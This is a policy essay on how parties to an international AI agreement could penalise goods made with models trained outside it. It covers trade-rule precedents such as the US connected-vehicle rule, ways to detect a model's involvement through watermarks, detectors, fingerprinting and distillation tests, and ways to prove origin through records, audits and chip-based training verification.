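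It would also have to decide which value to count. Suppose a factory sells 10,000 valves at $40 each, for a total of $400,000. It spent $20,000 on the design, including a $200 subscription to an outside model, and the design would have cost $60,000 more without the model. The subscription is 0.05 per cent of sales, the whole design 5 per cent and the saving 15 per cent. A 10 per cent minimum would cover the valves only if the saving is counted. The saving is the closest of the three to the factory's competitive advantage but the hardest to check, because it depends on what the design would have cost without the model.

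The subscription price is the easiest figure to document, but it would be a poor measure of AI's share of a product and would get worse. As the price of using a model falls, its apparent share falls too, regardless of how much it contributes. Gomes cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which found that the price of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

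US export controls have long included a minimum-content rule. The Export Administration Regulations can require a licence for a foreign-made product sent from one foreign country to another if it contains enough American parts or software. The usual threshold is 25 per cent of the product's value, or 10 per cent for a few embargoed destinations such as Iran. Only content that would itself need a licence for that destination counts, so ordinary parts such as screws usually don't. Some sensitive items have no minimum threshold.

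Like the American calculation, an AI rule could count only the inputs that concern the agreement. But the American calculation covers only what a foreign product contains, so the valve's share would be zero.

### Naming the products in advance

A government can regulate a few chosen products closely instead of measuring small shares in every product. The US Commerce Department did this in January 2025 with its rule on connected vehicles, which are cars that exchange data with outside networks. The department feared that China or Russia could compel companies to hand over drivers' data or allow remote control of the cars.

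The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security first considered covering six systems in its connected-vehicle rule, including batteries and driver assistance. Most of those who commented on the plan wanted fewer, and the final rule covers only the systems that let a car communicate wirelessly and those that can do all the driving (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain*, 2025). It bans covered Chinese and Russian software from model year 2027 and communications hardware from model year 2030 (eCFR, *ICTS Supply Chain*, 2025). Vehicles over 10,000 pounds are exempt.

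For those two systems, the definition of covered software sets no minimum amount. The parts makers' association asked the bureau whether the rule would apply to "a single line of code", according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026). The definition excludes firmware (software that directly controls a piece of hardware), most open-source code and some older components.

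A supplier's nationality depends on who controls it as well as where it is. Software counts as Chinese if a Chinese owner controls the company that wrote it, wherever the company is, but employing a Chinese citizen does not by itself make a Swedish company's code Chinese. Drafters of an AI rule would also have to decide whether the place of training or ownership matters. If a non-member's company trained a model in a member state, under that state's supervision, the model would be acceptable under a place-of-training rule but not under an ownership rule, even though the member's own regulator had approved it.

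The American rule goes further for carmakers under Chinese or Russian control. They may not sell connected cars with the covered systems in the United States even if the software and hardware come from elsewhere. Polestar, whose majority owner is the Chinese company Geely, announced in June 2026 that the department had refused it permission to sell cars from model year 2027 (Isidore, 2026, *Polestar says the Commerce Department is banning US sales of its cars*). None of the cars it sold in the United States came from Chinese factories, and one model was built in South Carolina.

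Geely also owns most of Volvo Cars, which received permission. According to Kothari's *Polestar Still Has No Idea Why The U.S. Kicked It Out*, Polestar argues that its South Carolina model shares its software and production line with a Volvo that remains on sale. In August, Polestar was still waiting for an explanation, though it had not appealed. Engadget's *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* found no clear explanation either. Sweden's trade minister said that he had worked closely with Volvo to meet the requirements and that Polestar had not asked for the same help. A New Jersey dealer has sued Polestar, alleging that it had long planned to leave and used the decision as an excuse.

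The department does not publish its decisions on individual applications, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had a good reason to treat the two companies differently. Unpublished decisions would be a serious defect in an output penalty, which is meant to change behaviour, because a valve-maker has little reason to pay for a different model if it can't predict whether officials will then admit its valves.

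More encouragingly, a rule on a few components can change decisions several steps up the supply chain. General Motors set a 2027 deadline for some suppliers to remove Chinese parts from their own supply chains, AsiaOne reports. Pirelli, which makes internet-connected tyres and has a large Chinese shareholder, said it would start making the affected product in the United States, and the Italian government limited the shareholder's power to appoint directors. But the rule took effect only with the 2027 models, so it is too early to say how much banned software will get through.

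Compliance has also been hard for companies that wanted to comply. Jacobs reports in *US bans Chinese software from connected cars, triggering a major industry overhaul* that carmakers had to trace code through several layers of suppliers, some of whom refused to reveal it because it was their intellectual property. Ford sought permission for an SUV because its software, though developed by Ford in the United States, is installed at a factory in China.

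In June 2026 the bureau simplified one part of the process by letting suppliers apply for approval of their own hardware or software. Eligible carmakers can then use the approved products without separate permission, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues New General Authorization 3, Creating A “Trusted Supplier” Program* (2026). An AI agreement could likewise approve a model once for every firm that uses it, so that thousands of valve-makers would not each have to investigate the same model.

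Pressure to widen the rule began before its first full model year ended. Yu (2026), in *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties*, describes proposed legislation whose ownership thresholds could affect carmakers based outside China. According to Dautermann (2026), in *Foley Automotive Update*, by October two senators had a bill to ban Chinese vehicles permanently but had postponed a vote on it to win more support.

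Limiting penalties to named sectors would work best for AI where few firms produce the goods and they already keep detailed development records, as drug companies do for regulators. Customs officers could identify the covered goods by their tariff codes and ignore everything else. The approach is weaker for components, because if the list includes aircraft but not valves, officials have to decide whether to penalize an aircraft containing a valve designed with a model trained outside the agreement. Penalizing it would in effect add many components to the list, while exempting it would let manufacturers buy their AI-designed parts from outside the agreement.

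The connected-vehicle rule's purpose is also easier to achieve. The department is worried about what software might do on American roads, and taking the software out of the car removes that danger. Trade penalties are aimed at training outside the agreement, and taking a model out of a toy does nothing about the training that produced it.

### Following the user or the tool

Two other American laws apply to products that contain nothing objectionable. Section 889 of the US defence act for 2019 covers certain equipment from five Chinese companies, including the telecoms firms Huawei and ZTE and the camera-maker Hikvision. Since August 2019 it has barred federal agencies from buying this equipment or systems that rely on it. Since August 2020 it has also barred them from giving contracts to firms that use the equipment, even in work that has nothing to do with the government. A company that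 sells office chairs to an agency can lose the contract because of the network equipment in its headquarters.

The equipment must be a "substantial or essential component" of a system or a critical part of its technology. Under the contracting rules, this means anything the system needs to work properly. The law exempts connections to other companies' networks, such as roaming, and equipment that can neither redirect users' data nor make that data visible. Contractors must make a reasonable inquiry but don't need to conduct an audit. The law's wide reach caused difficulties for the government too, and as the restriction on users took effect, the Director of National Intelligence gave the Defense Department a temporary waiver for low-risk purchases.

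Under this approach, a member government would refuse to buy from any firm that used outside models for important work. It would need to know only whether a valve-maker used outside models at all, not which model designed which valve. However, a company with no government customers could ignore the rule. Firms would also find it harder to check for outside models than for network equipment. A switch or a camera has a maker's label and stays in the building, whereas an employee can open an outside model in a browser. The Gartner survey suggests that many employers already fail to prevent this.

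US export control offers a precedent for covering goods because of the technology used to make them. Its foreign-direct-product rule applies American law to certain goods made abroad if specified American technology or software helped to produce them, even if the goods contain nothing American. In 2020 the Commerce Department extended the rule to cut off Huawei's supply of chips. Almost every advanced chip factory used American equipment, and chip designers relied on American software, so TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September.

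The rule shows that a government can regulate a product because of the software used to design it, and enforce the restriction on companies abroad. In 2023 the American disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei more than seven million drives that, according to the department, fell under the rule. But the department applies the rule to listed technologies and to particular destinations or customers. It also had unusual leverage because chip factories needed a continuing supply of American machines, parts and technical support, and it had few factories to watch.

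Members of an AI agreement would have no such hold over a factory using a downloaded model trained outside the agreement. The United States also knows which technology its own companies sell and uses the rule to restrict what foreigners do with it, while members would be using the rule to try to follow technology that outsiders made and could share freely.

### Which models count

Finally, the definition could be limited to products made with models above a training-compute threshold. EU law presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP pose systemic risk, and the European Commission uses 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP as a rough guide to whether a model is general-purpose, as Gomes explains. DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, would be covered at the lower threshold but not at the higher one. Trager and colleagues expect any such threshold to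 need adjusting as training methods improve.

A high threshold reduces the number of models that importers need to know about. It also exempts most of the small models that fit in a toy or run on a laptop. Gomes makes a similar point about EU law, whose strictest duties apply to the largest models although small ones increasingly run on ordinary hardware. Exempting small models may be acceptable for an agreement concerned with frontier training, because refusing entry to a toy that contains one would do little to discourage a developer from training a very large model.

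Members would need a rule for models trained before the agreement. They could penalise the use of these models immediately, which would give firms no time to switch, or exempt it permanently. The connected-vehicle rule falls between these options. Carmakers can keep using software components supplied before 17 March 2026, as long as no company controlled by a "foreign adversary" such as China or Russia maintains or changes them after that date.

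A similar exemption for AI would let a factory keep using an old model until the model's developer in a non-member state updated it. Even a security fix could end the exemption. Announcing a cut-off date in advance would also encourage developers to finish large training runs before that date. According to Jacobs, carmakers' suppliers reacted similarly, moving engineering teams out of China and transferring ownership of software before the deadline.

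A simpler alternative is to exempt products designed before the cut-off. Their designs can only have come from older models, so customs officers would not need to know which model was used. A valve could stay in production for twenty years without losing its exemption. The drawback is that new valves designed with the same old model would not be exempt.

Models derived from other models are harder to classify. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further to answer politically sensitive questions the Chinese original avoided. If the United States were a member and China were not, the agreement would have to specify whether R1 1776 counted as an American model.

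One option is to count only the latest round of training. R1 1776, Perplexity's version of DeepSeek-R1, would then be American, and any other outside model could take on a member state's origin after a small adjustment there. Another is to count every ancestor, which would keep R1 1776 Chinese however much anyone changed it. A third is to require a substantial change. Under EU law, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible for it only if the modification is significant, and the Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of a third of the compute used to train the original. For DeepSeek-R1 that is about 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, far more than Perplexity probably used. If the agreement banned training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, no firm in a member state could lawfully change the model enough to give it a new origin under this test.

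A model can also descend from another by training on its outputs. DeepSeek trained versions of Llama, a model from the American company Meta, on answers that DeepSeek-R1 had generated. The starting weights were American, but the training data and the company that did the training were Chinese. A rule that treated training on outputs as descent would cover these versions, but it could also cover almost any new model, because developers train on internet text and outside models generated some of it. Drafters could avoid this by counting only deliberate, large-scale training on another model's answers, if officials could prove it. They could not rely on a fixed list of model names. Gomes reports that by 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and users were increasingly adapting existing ones.

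Drafters could exempt open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, much as the connected-vehicle rule exempts open-source software. That rule's exemption ends if a company modifies the code for its own commercial purposes and does not publish the result. Under a similar exemption, R1 1776 would qualify because Perplexity published it, but a valve-maker's private adaptation of DeepSeek-R1 would not. The wording would need changing, since the vehicle rule's exemption requires human-readable source code and a model's weights are only numbers. A bigger concern is that developers in non-member states could avoid the penalty by publishing their models, which would spread the technology that the agreement is meant to control.

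Without the exemption, members have to address their own firms' use of outside models. A border measure would not apply to Perplexity, or to a valve-maker in a member state who used a downloaded outside model to design valves for the home market. It would penalize the same valve if it were imported. Domestic manufacturers would gain protection and could still use the outside model, which would make the measure harder to defend under trade law.

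The connected-vehicle rule avoids that difference by restricting sales as well as imports, so it could stop Polestar from selling cars built in South Carolina. An AI rule could likewise ban the sale of covered goods made with an outside model, whether they were made abroad or at home. Members would then have to inspect their own manufacturers and take away software that those firms had obtained free and built into their work. If a government was unwilling to do that, foreign valve-makers would have to give up tools that domestic ones could still use.

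## Testing a product for the model that made it

Most of these rules require officials to find out which model a firm used. Testing the product would be the simplest way, since it would not depend on the exporter's honesty or on access to foreign factories. The experts who advised the Montreal Protocol's parties considered testing goods for CFC residues for the same reason. Researchers have built tests that look for signs of AI in text and images, and others that identify a model from its behaviour. Some are very accurate, but none would work on the valve.

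### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's output. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually has several suitable tokens to choose from. In a common design, a secret key divides the possible tokens at each step into two halves, and the software makes the model choose more often from one of them, the favoured half. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens. In a 200-token passage written by a person, about 100 tokens should fall in the favoured half by chance, and only about one such passage in 75,000 would have 130 or more.

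Inspectors can therefore choose a false-alarm rate in advance and set the threshold to match. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a newer text watermark, tested this on one million unmarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each. Its lightweight detector produced false alarms about as often as the chosen threshold implied.

A developer can train one neural network to spread a hidden message across an image's pixels, through changes too small to see, and another to read it back. An unmarked image would match about half the bits of a 48-bit message by chance. If inspectors required 41 matching bits, about one unmarked image in three million would be mistaken for a marked one, assuming that each bit matches independently.

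These calculations are less reliable for translated text. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) describes tests on 500 marked and 500 unmarked passages of 200 tokens from a small Meta model, with thresholds set for false-alarm rates of 1 and 5 per cent. Those rates apply only to English text from the same model. Unmarked German or French text may score differently, so a customs officer with a translated manual would not know how often the test wrongly flags innocent exporters.

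The mark also becomes harder to detect when the text is reworded or translated. *An Ensemble Framework for Unbiased Language Model Watermarking* (2025) found this for every watermark it tested. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found the same for its own watermark, although longer texts kept more of the signal. A long manual might therefore still carry a detectable mark when a short label does not.

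The bigger problem for an output penalty is that the developer has to add the watermark and share the key. A developer in a non-member state has no reason to help foreign customs services refuse its output. Members could require their own developers to add watermarks, which would identify text from approved models, but unmarked text could still come from either a human writer or an unapproved model.

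### Detectors

Content detectors do not need the developer's help. They are models trained on many examples of human and machine writing to tell the two apart. GPTZero and Pangram, two commercial detectors, label a text as human, mixed or AI.

Both detectors do well on text written entirely by a human or entirely by a model. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested them on 200 human texts published before 2022 and on texts from three recent models, and neither made a mistake. But a sample of 200 cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5 per cent, or 15,000 wrong accusations per million human texts.

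*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports a much larger test, on 20,100 web pages from a control period whose text the study treats as human. Pangram flagged two pages as machine-written (about one in 10,000), while an openly available detector flagged 1,593, nearly 8 per cent. Results also varied by language. Pangram caught 71 per cent of machine-written text in languages other than English, and the open detector caught 36 per cent.

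General-purpose models can also do this job now. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), language models had false-alarm rates near zero on 9,687 human-written English documents, and the leading closed models matched trained detectors overall.

Mixed text, such as the model drafts that the translation agency's staff correct, is much harder to classify, and researchers do not agree on what to call it. *Frontier models need only one text* counts any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, even in a set where the model typically changed only 2 per cent of the words. Pangram requires more editing than that before it calls a text AI-assisted.

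Stricter definitions also produce more false alarms. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero on essays that university applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero rarely labelled them AI, but its false-alarm rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" labels as AI use and accepted lower-confidence results.

Detectors can also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared GPTZero with an earlier version of Pangram on 1,000 news articles, counting GPTZero's "mixed" label as AI. Of the 500 articles Pangram had labelled as AI, GPTZero labelled 108 as human, and of the 500 Pangram had labelled as human, it labelled ten as AI. Nobody knew for certain who had written the articles, so the comparison cannot show which detector was wrong. An importer could still use one detector's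 result to contest a seizure based on the other's.

### Goods that carry no trace

Text can carry a watermark because a writer can say the same thing in many ways, but the design of most manufactured goods allows much less variation. Design software could in principle hide a pattern in the last digits of a valve's dimensions. But if the file specifies a bore of 12.0037 millimetres and the factory works to a tolerance of 0.01 millimetres, the finished valve will not preserve the last two digits.

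A drug has almost no room for a mark that would identify the model that designed it. The active ingredient has the same molecular structure whether a chemist or a model proposed it, and changing the structure to add a mark would make a different drug. A chip layout has more room, since designers can often arrange the same circuit in several ways that work equally well. But an inspector could read the mark only with the layout file or a laboratory that could take the chip apart layer by layer. The developer would also need to have added a mark and explained how to find it.

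A detector for designs would need thousands of valves, molecules or layouts whose designers were known, and it would have to distinguish AI designs from those made with older software. Engineers have used optimisation programs for decades, and those programs also produce shapes no person would draw.

Inspectors could instead test the paperwork that comes with the goods, such as a manual or a safety sheet, but that would only tell them how the paperwork was written. One factory may design its valves by hand and have an outside model write the instructions, while another may design its valves with the model and write the instructions by hand.

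### Identifying a model from its answers

If the product is a model, or contains one as the talking toy does, an inspector can question it. Models differ in their knowledge, phrasing and responses to odd requests, and these differences can serve as a fingerprint. The inspector puts the same questions to the unknown model and to known ones, then looks for the closest match. *AdaptPrint* (2026) builds each question from the model's earlier answers, for example by asking it to continue or explain them, and reports better results than earlier methods that use fixed questions.

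A fingerprint can be much less accurate on new models than on those used to develop it. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested whether two online services ran models from the same family by sending both the same prompts and comparing how many tokens each reported. The method made no errors on the services used to develop it. The researchers then fixed their thresholds and tried it on services they had set aside. It gave a usable result in only 50 per cent of cases, and it recognised only 50 per cent of the related pairs it could assess. If usable results were equally common among related and unrelated pairs, the method would find about a quarter of all related pairs.

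The operator of an online service can also change the model behind it. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, claims in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that the Chinese company Moonshot AI passed some of its customers' requests to Claude while presenting the service as its Kimi model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* puts the number at almost 300,000 requests in ten days. If the claim is true, customers who believed they were using an outside model received answers from an American one. An inspector who had fingerprinted the service a week earlier could have identified the wrong model. A toy with the model stored inside it is easier to check, because the model stays the same unless someone updates it.

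### Testing for descent

Fingerprints can match a model to a known one, but members may also need to know which model it was derived from. R1 1776, Perplexity's version of DeepSeek-R1, is an easy case because both companies published their weights, so an inspector can compare them directly. Inferring lineage from a model's answers alone "remains challenging", according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025).

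One approach, described in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), is to give a suspected descendant and its possible parent many varied prompts and count how often their outputs match. Unrelated models sometimes match too, so the test also counts how often a group of control models match the possible parent. If the suspect matches significantly more often than the controls do, it is probably a descendant.

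The test in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on the order of the training examples, which developers usually shuffle at random. Later examples leave a stronger trace in a model than earlier ones, so a descendant's output should correlate with the order in which the original model received its examples, while an unrelated model's output should not. The test can work on text alone, without access to the suspect model. But the original developer has to reveal the training order, and a developer in a non-member state could refuse.

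The hardest case is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The student may share none of the teacher's weights. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found that they could identify the teacher by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. For each possible teacher, they calculate

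score = L<sub>earlier</sub> − L<sub>student</sub>

where L is the model's average error per token when it predicts that teacher's answers. A high score means that the student has become much better at predicting them.

Suppose the earlier version has an error of 1.5 on teacher A's answers and 0.9 on teacher B's, while the student has errors of 1.0 and 0.8. The student has improved by 0.5 on A's answers and by 0.1 on B's, so A is the more likely teacher. The student still predicts B's answers better, but only because they were already easier for the earlier version to predict.

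The researchers trained 24 students from four small models, using three teachers and two sets of prompts, and kept the 19 that improved. The method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19, while random guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time. Using the student's error alone, without the comparison to an earlier version, the method was right for about 29 per cent of the students taught by Llama and none of the others.

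Choosing among four teachers is easier than deciding whether a model had a teacher at all. Rawat and colleagues call a model distilled only if the leading candidate beats the runner-up by a set margin on two groups of prompts. The method also needs a suitable earlier version and the probabilities that the models assign to each token, which many online services do not provide. The researchers studied students with a single teacher in the last stage of training, whereas commercial developers may use several teachers at several stages. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) applies a related comparison to image classifiers and generators, so the approach is not limited to text.

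Except for the test based on training order, all of this evidence concerns models that an examiner can query or download, but a factory that ships valves does not ship the model used to make them.

### Accusations of distillation in 2026

American laboratories made many claims about distillation in 2026, but differed in how firmly they blamed particular companies. Google DeepMind reported theft from its systems in February without attributing it to anyone, according to Mint's *American labs say China’s AI tigers are copycats*. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

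In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic said with "high confidence" that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It based this on internet addresses, details attached to the requests and the infrastructure behind them, sometimes with support from other companies. It did not cite a test of the rivals' models.

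By September, Anthropic had detected further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot. The largest came from Alibaba, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July, and Anthropic said Alibaba had used the results to train three versions of its Qwen models. Alibaba denied wrongdoing when Anthropic first accused it in June, and nobody had independently verified the allegations then, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic-Alibaba dispute puts AI distillation under spotlight*.

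OpenAI was more cautious about Moonshot. In July its president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained its new Kimi K3 model on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. In September OpenAI said that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of an attempt that July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It logged 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users, but Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI was not sure a single actor was behind them all and did not say how often they succeeded. Moonshot had denied making Kimi K3 by distillation.

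The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused six companies and listed the American models that several of them had allegedly copied. At least one entry does not fit its dates. The agencies include GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, so the agencies may be wrong about the period rather than about GPT-5.

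China's commerce ministry called the accusations baseless and said that American developers had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. Sequoia Capital's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?* reports that the American laboratory Thinking Machines, for example, used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of fine-tuning its Inkling model. The security agencies say that Moonshot trained an earlier Kimi model on answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. If both accounts are right, Inkling may have been trained indirectly on GPT-4o's answers.

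The laboratories' evidence is good for showing who collected the answers, but weaker for showing how much those answers contributed to a finished model. Outsiders cannot check the evidence without the laboratories' private records. The laboratories also compete with the companies they accuse, and one of Rawat's co-authors on the academic work is from OpenAI.

Members of an AI agreement would have even less evidence. The American laboratories could investigate because they owned the teacher model and saw the requests sent to it. If a member wanted to know whether one of its own developers had used an outside model as a teacher, the records of requests would belong to a company in a non-member state. If the developer had downloaded the teacher and run it privately, no outside company would have any record of the requests.

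### A million items at the border

Suppose officials had a test for outside models that worked on every kind of product, and firms had used an outside model to make 50,000 of a million items arriving at the border. If the test caught 90 per cent of these and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the rest, it would flag 45,000 items correctly and 47,500 incorrectly. Fewer than half of the flags would be right, and the test would miss 5,000 items made with an outside model.

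If officials seized everything the test flagged, they would stop more lawful goods than unlawful ones. The test would still help them choose which shipments to examine, because a flagged item would be about ten times as likely as a random one to involve an outside model.

| Items made with an outside model | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
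| 5% | 5% | 45,000 | 47,500 | 49% |
| 1% | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 45,000 | 950 | 98% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

The second row implies that flags become less reliable if the penalty succeeds. If exporters respond by giving up outside models, and the share of items made with them falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the share of flags that are correct falls from 49 per cent to 15 per cent, even though the test is as good as before. A false-alarm rate that officials could accept in the first year might therefore be too high a few years later.

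A second test would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Applied to the 92,500 flagged items with the same error rates, it would confirm 40,500 correctly and 2,375 incorrectly, so about 94 per cent of the remaining flags would be right. It would also miss another 4,500 items. Some evidence suggests that different detectors make different mistakes. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, the open detector wrongly flagged 1,593 of the 20,100 control pages, and Pangram flagged none of those 1,593.

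Pangram's own rate on those pages, one false alarm in 10,000, would produce only about 95 wrong flags in the example. But Pangram and GPTZero distinguish AI from human writing, whereas the penalty depends on which AI a firm used. Suppose AI contributed to 20 per cent of a million imported documents, and a quarter of those involved an outside model. A perfect detector would flag 200,000 documents, but 150,000 would be lawful because their authors had used permitted models.

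Importers would also find it hard to challenge a wrong flag. If a company drew its valve by hand, nothing in the valve would prove it. Officials who seized goods because of a test would in practice be asking the company for its design records, which they could request without running the test.

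## Proving origin by records and certificates

A company accused of designing a valve with a model trained outside the agreement can defend itself only with documents about the design work. The documents must connect the valve to a design file, the file to the software that produced it, the software to a particular model, and the model to the place and scale of its training. Good records can support each connection, but they are much better at showing that a firm used a permitted model than that it used no other.

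### From the customs declaration to the audit

Importers already declare the origin, value and tariff code of their goods. A member government could also require them to declare that nobody used an outside model to design or make the goods. This would cost little and give officials someone within their jurisdiction to punish if the declaration is false. But a valve wholesaler, for example, rarely knows how the factory designs its valves, so it has to ask the factory, which has to ask its design contractor and toolmaker. A careless answer from any of them can make the declaration false.

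A model provider's usage logs are stronger evidence because they come from someone other than the exporter. When an engineer consults a model over the internet, the provider can record the account, the time, the model and often the whole exchange, and could send the factory a signed summary. The provider may still be wrong or dishonest about the model, as Anthropic's claim about Moonshot's customers suggests. If the factory runs a downloaded model on its own computers, it holds the only log and can edit it. To guard against this, the factory could give a third party a hash of each day's log, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Later edits would then be detectable, though the factory could still leave requests out of the log before making the hash.

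An auditor can also rerun the logged requests on the permitted model to see whether it gives the same answers. This would expose an invented log, but it would not expose an engineer who gets a shape from an outside model on a private laptop and then asks the permitted model to draw it, because every entry in that log would be genuine.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe and Microsoft, publishes a standard for attaching signed records to files. Each record, called a manifest, describes how someone created and edited the file and includes a hash of its contents. The software or device that creates the manifest signs it with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed it and whether the file has changed since. A manifest can record that an AI model generated an image, and programs that later edit the file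 can add their own manifests to keep a history of the changes.

A signature shows who vouched for a statement, but not that the statement is true. Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera in September 2025 after a photographer got the camera to sign an image it had not captured. Manifests are easy to lose. A screenshot does not preserve them, so a missing manifest is not evidence of which model a firm used. Members could make manifests compulsory for design files, but makers of design software would first have to adopt a standard written mainly for media. An inspector would then have to measure the valve to confirm that it matched the file. Even if it did, the factory could have copied an outside model's design by hand into a file whose manifest did not list that model.

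Products that contain a model are easier to document. Software companies already give customers lists of the code in their products, which customers use to check for known security flaws. Two common formats for these lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for AI models and training data. For the talking toy, the list could include the model's name, version and parent model, and an inspector could compare the hash on the list with the hash of the file in the toy's memory. The valve contains no software, so an ordinary list would be empty. CycloneDX also has fields for how a manufacturer made a component, so the valve-maker could name its design tools, but nobody could check that entry by examining the valve.

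Checking whether a factory used AI trained outside the agreement would take an audit. An auditor could question engineers, search their computers and look for payments to AI companies. Suppose a factory has 200 designs, ten of them made with an outside model, and the auditor examines 20 at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the ten is about 66 per cent, and the auditor would still have to recognise that an outside model was used. Auditors also have a reason to be lenient if the factory chooses and pays them. For forced labour, *An International Blueprint for Forced Labor Import Bans* (Murphy, 2026) recommends that the enforcement authority appoint the verifier and receive the report, while the company pays.

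Finally, the government has to punish false statements heavily enough to deter them. In the earlier example, an outside model saved the valve factory $60,000 in design costs. If officials uncover one false statement in twenty, the expected fine exceeds that saving only if the fine is above $1.2 million, three times the factory's sales of $400,000. A member government cannot easily collect that much from a foreign factory, but it can collect it from the importer, who may have believed the factory's statement.

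### Separate goods or balanced books

Records of origin have to be passed on each time a product is sold. Since the 1990s, the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), a non-profit body that sets standards for forestry, has required certificates both for forests and for the companies that process and trade their wood. Each company states the wood's status on its invoices and is audited regularly. If a company without a certificate buys the wood and resells it, the next buyer can no longer claim that it is certified.

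Companies can track certified wood by keeping it physically separate and passing the claim on with it, or by mixing it with other wood and balancing the quantities. Under the second method, a mill that buys 60 cubic metres of certified wood and 40 of other wood, and turns half of the total into board, can sell 30 of its 50 cubic metres of board with an FSC claim, even though nobody knows which forest any particular board came from. The other wood must still meet a basic standard that excludes, for example, illegally logged wood.

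Balancing is cheaper because the mill needs only one saw line and one warehouse. It still serves the FSC's purpose, because a buyer who pays extra for certified board increases demand for certified wood by the same amount, whichever board the buyer receives. But a dishonest company can sell more wood as certified than it bought as certified. Auditors who visit one company at a time may miss the discrepancy, so the FSC also compares sellers' records with buyers'.

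A valve-maker could also run two design offices, one that uses only permitted models and another for markets without these penalties. The offices would need separate computers and staff, because an engineer who moved between them could reproduce a design from memory.

Balancing would not work for AI-designed goods, because a single design can yield any number of valves, whereas a cubic metre of certified wood yields a limited amount of board. If members instead counted requests to models, a factory making 60 per cent of its requests to permitted models could sell 60 per cent of its valves without penalty. It could raise that share by sending a permitted model thousands of pointless questions, and it would still be paying the outside developer, whose income the penalty is meant to reduce.

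### Proving how a model was trained

Even a perfect record of the valve's design would only identify the AI model used. Officials would still need evidence showing where the developer trained that model or whether the training met the standard.

Trager and colleagues would require developers to describe the training procedure, data and hardware before a run begins. They expect regulators to be able to check that the run took place on that hardware, and cite a method from Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In Shavit's proposal, a chip's built-in software occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights at intervals. Inspectors later collect fingerprints from a sample of chips and ask the developer to show where each one fits in a transcript.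 Fingerprints from a concealed run would not fit any. Inspectors also repeat short stretches of the training to check that one saved copy of the weights leads to the next.

Counting chips or reading electricity meters would not be enough to rule out a banned training run. At half their rated speed, 1,000 Nvidia H100s take about 23 days to perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's drafts. An owner could say that the chips had spent six months answering customers' questions, but the electricity bill would look much the same if they had spent one of those months on a banned run.

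A transcript must also cover where the model came from. If the initial weights came from another model, inspectors need that model's transcript as well. If the training text includes an outside model's answers, the new model is derived from that model, even if the developer can repeat every training step faithfully.

Hardware attestation would reduce the need to trust the developer. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. The inspector sends the chip a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old reply. The chip measures the software it has loaded and returns a report signed with its key, which the inspector checks against the manufacturer's records. Nvidia's H100 can already do this for its firmware and security settings. In January 2026 Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin systems would extend the protected mode to a rack of 72 graphics processors. These reports do not show how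 much training took place. To measure that, the chip would have to run approved software that counted operations, and inspectors would have to account for chips that sent no reports.

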